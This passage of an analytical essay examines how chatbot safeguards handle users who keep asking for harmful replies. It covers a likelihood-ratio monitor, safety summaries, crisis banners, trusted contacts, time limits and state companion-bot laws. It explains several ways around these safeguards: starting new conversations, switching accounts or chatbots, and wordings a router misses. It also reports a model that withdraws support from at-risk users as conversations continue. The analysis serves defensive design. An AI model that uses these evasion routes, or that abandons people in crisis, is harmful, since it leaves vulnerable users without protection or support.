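A chatbot can also try to make users less likely to ask again. In the earlier example with a 1.4% failure rate, if the chance that a user tries again after each safe reply drops from 99% to 90%, the share of users who eventually get a harmful reply falls from 59% to 12%.

When the frightened user asks about the family for the fourth time, the chatbot could point out that they have asked before and ask whether anything new has happened. If something has, the chatbot should treat the question as new. If nothing has, it could decline to repeat the reassurance and ask how the user is coping with the uncertainty. To find out whether this works, the developer would also need to count later attempts in other conversations, since an offended user may start again in a new one.

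The developer has to decide whether this should be a fixed rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules. But it says rules are most useful when errors would be very serious, when a model's judgement may not be robust, or when a lack of firm commitments would reward manipulation. The last condition applies to persistence, because users who sometimes succeed on the tenth request have a reason to keep asking.

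The constitution also cautions that a model that learned always to recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this did not help the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Askell and colleagues write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

A rule against giving in to repeated requests must also be hard for the conversation to override. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, since replaced, gave platform-level instructions priority over users' requests but let context implicitly override guidelines (OpenAI, 2025). Every new message adds context, so a safeguard against persistence would be weak if it were only a guideline.

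Consistent refusal can also do harm. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients who disclosed one risk factor for suicide in each message. The clinicians labeled 829 replies from the open model OLMo 2 32B. Only 14% of the replies invited the user to keep talking about the danger, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-injury in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance when the disclosure came in the first message.

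The model nearly always expressed sympathy and encouraged people to seek support, and it acknowledged risk more often in later replies. A grader looking only for harmful advice could therefore have rated these conversations as safe. But Judd and colleagues argue that withdrawal may leave a person feeling dismissed and less willing to seek help. They cite research that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. The study covered one model, tested new disclosures rather than repeated questions, and did not measure the effect on real users. Still, it suggests that when a chatbot refuses to confirm the plot or help with a dangerous plan, it should also invite the person to keep talking.

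Ending the conversation is the most complete form of withdrawal. If a chatbot ended the conversation after five attempts, a 1.4% risk per attempt would give a cumulative risk of 6.8%, compared with 51% after 50 attempts. But a user could open ten conversations and ask five times in each, which would bring the risk back to 51%.

### Detecting persistence without constant false alarms

A system has to recognise persistence before it can respond to it. Suppose a program flags messages that repeat a request the chatbot has already declined or answered in a way the user didn't want. It flags 30% of messages from at-risk users and at most 2% of ordinary messages. Both the program and these percentages are hypothetical.

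Raising an alarm after a fixed number of flags would not work well, because flags accumulate in long conversations. If each ordinary message has a 2% chance of being flagged, a rule that raises the alarm at the third flag would do so in 76% of ordinary 200-message conversations. The company would be making the same mistake as a researcher who tests after every batch of data without correcting for the repeated tests.

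A likelihood-ratio monitor avoids this problem. It gives each conversation a score that starts at 1. A flag is 15 times as likely in an at-risk conversation as in an ordinary one (30% compared with 2%), so each flag multiplies the score by 15. An unflagged message is less likely in an at-risk conversation (70% compared with 98%), so each one multiplies the score by 0.71. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1,000.

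In an ordinary conversation, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 15 + 0.98 × 0.714 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to rise on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If such a gambler had more than a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, they could plan to stop there and would expect to finish with more than $1, which is impossible with fair bets. This is Ville's inequality: the chance that the score ever reaches k is at most 1/k. An ordinary conversation therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, however long it lasts and however often the monitor checks. The same limit prevents an experimenter from reliably misleading a Bayesian by choosing when to stop.

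Three flags in a row raise the score to 3,375 and set off the alarm. If the flags are further apart, the third is enough only if it comes by the sixth message, and the fourth only if it comes by the fifteenth. Half of at-risk conversations set off the alarm within 12 messages, and the average is about 14. Many users would have received a harmful reply or stopped asking by then. Lowering the threshold to 20 would set off the alarm in half of these conversations within six messages, but would raise the limit on false alarms to 5%.

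If only one conversation in 1,000 involves an at-risk user, up to half the alarms could be false even if the monitor catches every real case. An alarm is therefore a better reason to check replies more strictly, or to ask what has changed, than to end the conversation.

The guarantee holds only if every ordinary message has at most a 2% chance of being flagged, whatever came before it. An average of 2% is not enough. Suppose 5% of ordinary conversations are with students who repeat questions while revising for an exam, and the monitor flags 40% of their messages but no other ordinary messages. The average is still 2%, but the monitor would raise a false alarm for nearly every student who continued long enough. An error in the 30% figure for at-risk users matters less because it would change how quickly the monitor detects them, but not the limit on false alarms.

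The monitor is also slow to detect when a user becomes distressed partway through a conversation. After 50 ordinary messages without a flag, the score is about one 20-millionth, and it would typically take about 40 at-risk messages to raise it to 1,000. Preventing the score from falling below 1 would fix the delay, but it would break the guarantee that holds for conversations of any length. A developer could instead divide the starting score of 1 among many monitors that start at different messages, and add up their scores. Ville's inequality still applies to the total, but each monitor's score has to grow more because it starts lower.

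A new conversation resets the score to 1. Two flags raise it only to 225, so a user who asked twice in each of 25 conversations would make 50 attempts without setting off the alarm.

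## Safeguards that follow a user across conversations

A safeguard that reads only the current conversation can't take into account what the user asked in earlier ones. The frightened user may have asked about the family 11 times on Monday and received a careful answer each time. If the user asks again in a new conversation on Tuesday, it looks to the chatbot like a new user's first question.

Starting a new conversation also clears away any harmful agreement that the chatbot would otherwise tend to repeat. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, warns that a chatbot's memory can sustain delusions across conversations. A company therefore has to choose what to carry over. A note that the user has talked about hurting someone helps a safeguard, but one saying that the user's family is plotting against them could pass that false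 belief on to the next conversation.

### Safety summaries

In August 2025, OpenAI was researching how ChatGPT could respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another. The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described its solution, safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. The notes are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory for personalisation, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For example, a question about the dangerous dose of a medicine is more concerning if the same person wrote about wanting to die two days earlier.

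OpenAI keeps the summaries for "a limited time", but the announcement does not give the period or mention any way for users to read or correct them. It reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

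These appear to be relative improvements, and OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 56%, which would leave many failures, or from 70% to 97%, which would leave few. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, one that rose by 52% must have started at 66% or less, so ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the tests on harm to others across conversations. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be lower.

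In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. But all the tests measured replies, so they don't show whether the summaries made anyone safer.

The safeguard also covers only self-harm and harm to others. It would probably miss the frightened user unless they mentioned violence, and it is not designed for an anxious person who asks for reassurance every day. OpenAI says it may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity.

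OpenAI reported further gains with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The following month, Common Sense Media found after extensive testing that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). That finding is about the whole product, so it is only indirect evidence about the summaries.

### How other safeguards work

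Other safeguards can make a harmful reply less likely, reduce the number of attempts, or bring in another person.

| Safeguard | Makes a harmful reply less likely | Reduces further attempts | Brings in another person | Effect of a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summary | Yes | Not directly | No | Keeps working until the note expires |
| Routing to another model | Yes, if that model is safer | Not directly | No | May have to detect the danger again |
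| Crisis banner | No | Possibly | If the user contacts a helpline | May have to detect the danger again |
| Trusted contact | No | Possibly | Yes | Stays linked to the account |
| Break reminder | No | Possibly | No | Depends on how the company measures time |
| Daily time limit | No | Yes | No | Keeps working |

**Routing.** OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of conversations to models better suited to them. Suppose the usual model gives harmful replies 1.4% of the time, the other model 0.3% of the time, and the router catches 80% of dangerous messages. The chance of at least one harmful reply in 50 independent attempts then falls from 51% to 23%. But if the router always misses a particular wording, the chance stays at 51% for a user who keeps using it. OpenAI reported that an update in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory responses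 by 65% to 80%, but that figure measures the new default model, not the router.

**Crisis banners.** Anthropic's published protocol describes a system that detects possible thoughts of suicide or self-harm and shows a banner with links to crisis services. Claude can continue the conversation while the banner is on screen. The protocol doesn't report how many people use the links. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which "warm handoffs", where a provider personally connects the patient with further care, worked significantly better than electronic referrals. A banner is closer to an electronic referral, so showing one is weak evidence that the user got help.

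**Trusted contacts.** OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept within a week. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case and aim to finish within an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message without any details of the chat.

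OpenAI appears to have published no evidence on whether these messages help. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a company spokesperson said the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. When an NPR producer set up a new account, ChatGPT did not mention the feature. The feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and when the producer asked the voice version about it, it suggested that the producer might be thinking of another app. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and colleagues, people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, which suggests that some people want the feature but does not show that it prevents suicides.

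**Break reminders and time limits.** ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use. For users known to be minors, California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a reminder at least every three hours. A newer state law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), removes that requirement. From July 2027, it limits minors by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change these limits.

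A user who asks a question every two minutes could ask 90 times before a three-hour reminder. If each attempt independently carried a 1.4% risk, the chance of at least one harmful reply by then would be 72%. A two-hour daily limit would allow 60 attempts and reduce that chance to 57%. The limit covers all the time spent with one company's companion chatbots, so opening a new conversation would not get around it. But the user could come back the next day, and after a week at this rate a harmful reply would be almost certain. Time limits help most if the user's worry or determination fades during the wait.

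### What to do when most alarms are false

Most of these safeguards depend on detecting users at risk, which is hard because such users are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose a detector flags 90% of these users and correctly leaves 99% of everyone else alone. Among one million users, the results would be:

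| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, about 12%, are at risk. The flag is still strong evidence, since it raises the probability that a user is at risk from 0.15% to 12%. But there are so many users who aren't at risk that even a 1% error rate among them produces more than seven false alarms for every correct flag.

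A response is acceptable at this precision if its benefit to one person at risk outweighs its harm to about seven people who are not. More careful replies and crisis banners probably meet this test. Anthropic's system deliberately shows its banner to people who are worried about someone else or working on fiction about suicide, because an unnecessary banner does little harm.

Notifying a relative because of the flag alone would be much harder to justify. Human review helps. If reviewers independently recognised 90% of the true cases and rejected 90% of the false alarms, 55% of the cases they confirmed would be real, but the process would miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, compared with 150 for the detector alone. Reviewers might also repeat some of the detector's mistakes, because they read the same conversations.

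Review also takes a lot of work. NPR estimates that more than a million people discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT each week. If one million people are 0.15% of its users, this detector would flag about 7.6 million people a week, or 45,000 an hour. OpenAI's small review team could not handle that many. A company could review only users who opt in or wait for stronger signs of danger, but it would miss more people who need help.

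Calling the police or forcing someone into hospital would be unacceptable if only 12% of flags were correct. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that made such referrals. Even a correct flag does not mean that the user will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

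Checking users every week adds to the false alarms, just as repeated testing does for a researcher. If the detector wrongly flags an ordinary user 1% of the time, and its errors are independent from week to week, 41% of ordinary users will get at least one false flag in a year. If the company kept each flag for a year, the same share would have one on record at any time. Keeping flags for four weeks would reduce this to 4%, but the company would then have no record of the earlier flag when a user at risk returned after five weeks. But errors are unlikely to be independent. A crime novelist might be wrongly flagged every week, so false flags would affect fewer people, but some of them repeatedly.

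### Privacy and the risk of silence

A safeguard can fail if people hide their distress to avoid it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. Suppose 1,000 people at risk use a chatbot, and a detector catches 90% of those who disclose their thoughts. It would catch 900 if everyone spoke openly, but only 630 if fear of an alert kept 300 silent. Those 300 would also miss the supportive reply they might have received without the alerts. There appear to be no published figures on how many users react this way.

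Safety summaries probably deter fewer people than alerts, because they affect only what the chatbot writes. They still require the company to keep sensitive information, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack protections equivalent to American medical privacy law. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to a harmless request, and the user might never know why. Letting users see and correct their summaries would help, but it would also let someone with a dangerous plan remove the warning.

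Trusted Contact protects privacy better because users choose the contact and can remove them at any time. But the people who most need help may never sign up. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. She doubted that a bot could help them overcome their reluctance to reach out.

If such alerts were extended to delusions, the chatbot might message a relative whom the frightened user suspects of plotting against them, and the user could take the message as proof of the plot.

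### Switching accounts and companies

Users can bypass an account-based safeguard unintentionally. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that the trusted contact feature works only on personal accounts, so it would not protect the same person on a work account. It also would not help someone who borrowed a partner's account, as one Reddit user did to get a frank opinion from ChatGPT.

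Companies could link more accounts belonging to the same person by checking users' identities, but all users would lose some privacy. Identity checks would also do nothing about a user who switches to another company's chatbot.

A user who tries several chatbots and stops at the first yes is relying on the most agreeable one available. Suppose three chatbots give harmful replies 0.1%, 1.4% and 10% of the time, and the user asks each one up to ten times. If all replies are independent, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply is 70%. Removing every failure from the safest chatbot would reduce that chance only to 69.7%, while bringing the worst one down to 1.4% would reduce it to 25%. The company with the best safeguards can therefore do little to protect this user, and stricter refusals could drive the user to the worst chatbot sooner.

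Companies' policies differ enough that a user who felt dismissed by one chatbot could easily find another that would keep talking. When Saltz and Leibowicz compared public policies in February 2026, Google's policy called for sending high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI's combined empathy with directions to professional care, and DeepSeek had no public policy on suicide and self-harm. Most people won't try three chatbots, though, and switching can also help, as it did for Allan Brooks when Gemini contradicted ChatGPT.

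### A proposal for shared guidance

Partnership on AI wants companies to agree on how chatbots should respond to suicide and self-harm. In March 2026 it brought together more than 50 people at OpenAI's New York offices, including clinicians, AI company staff and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* says the organisation will set up a lasting advisory group and publish three to five consensus best practices, with detailed guidance on how to implement and evaluate them. It also calls for independent evaluation, because companies currently judge their own methods.

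Participants made shared benchmarks a near-term priority. They also wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversation data for researchers, so that it would not stay inside any one company. This data could help researchers learn how often people return after a careful answer. A register that tracked named users across companies would be far more intrusive, and the primer does not propose one.

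The primer distinguishes between evaluating a single reply, a long conversation, several conversations and a whole account. Benchmarks for the last two would come closest to measuring the risk to a persistent user. A company could run the same simulated user through 20 new conversations and report whether any of them produced a harmful reply.

The proposal's main weakness is that it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft took part in the workshop, but in the three-chatbot example nearly all the benefit comes from improving the worst chatbot. Guidance that only careful companies follow would leave the user's risk almost unchanged. The guidance is also unfinished. Partnership on AI says in a later analysis, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, that the infrastructure for coordinated action does not yet exist, and that rules in different jurisdictions may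 contradict each other or lack supporting evidence.

### What the laws require companies to count

Laws can bind companies that ignore voluntary guidance. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares American state laws on companion chatbots, which most of the laws define as human-like systems that sustain a relationship with the user. All 12 require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Only Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

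| Law | Duty | What the company must report or document |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Number of referral notices each year |
| New York | Detect and refer such users; remind users that they are not talking to a human | No count in the sections setting out these duties |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Refer such users, and do more if they continue | Number of referrals each year |
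| California, SB 1119 | Limit minors' time and assess risks to them | Risk assessments and independent audits |

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) comes closest to addressing persistence. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the company must use clinical best practices to provide "additional intervention". An earlier draft, *A-Eng. SB 1546*, only required the chatbot to repeat the referral until the user stopped expressing such thoughts. The final text does not specify whether the requirement applies when the user continues in a new conversation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*.

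In New York, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires the chatbot to state that it is not human at the start of an interaction and every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. Neither section requires more help for a user who keeps asking.

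California's SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, does more to follow a minor across conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 with OpenAI's support. The law requires a chatbot's memory of past conversations to be off by default but exempts information needed for the child's safety, which appears to leave room for safety summaries. It also requires reasonable measures against excessive flattery. Lecher reports that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law's text allows a company facing a credible and imminent threat to give the child direct access to a crisis helpline instead.

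A user could avoid the safeguards in these laws by switching to a chatbot they don't cover. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. The rules may also vary more from state to state, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

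From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report how many referral notices they issued in the previous year. Like OpenAI's count of messages, this total will not show how many people were involved, so it will not reveal persistence. It could rise because more users were in danger or because the company got better at detecting them. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have counted how often companies detected suicidal thoughts and how often chatbots raised the subject themselves. Those figures would have given a fuller picture, but they would still have measured the number of events, not the number of people.

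A company could report how many users received one notice, two to five notices, or more than five, without naming anyone. SB 243 limits the required report to the number of notices and descriptions of the company's protocols, but the company could publish this breakdown separately.
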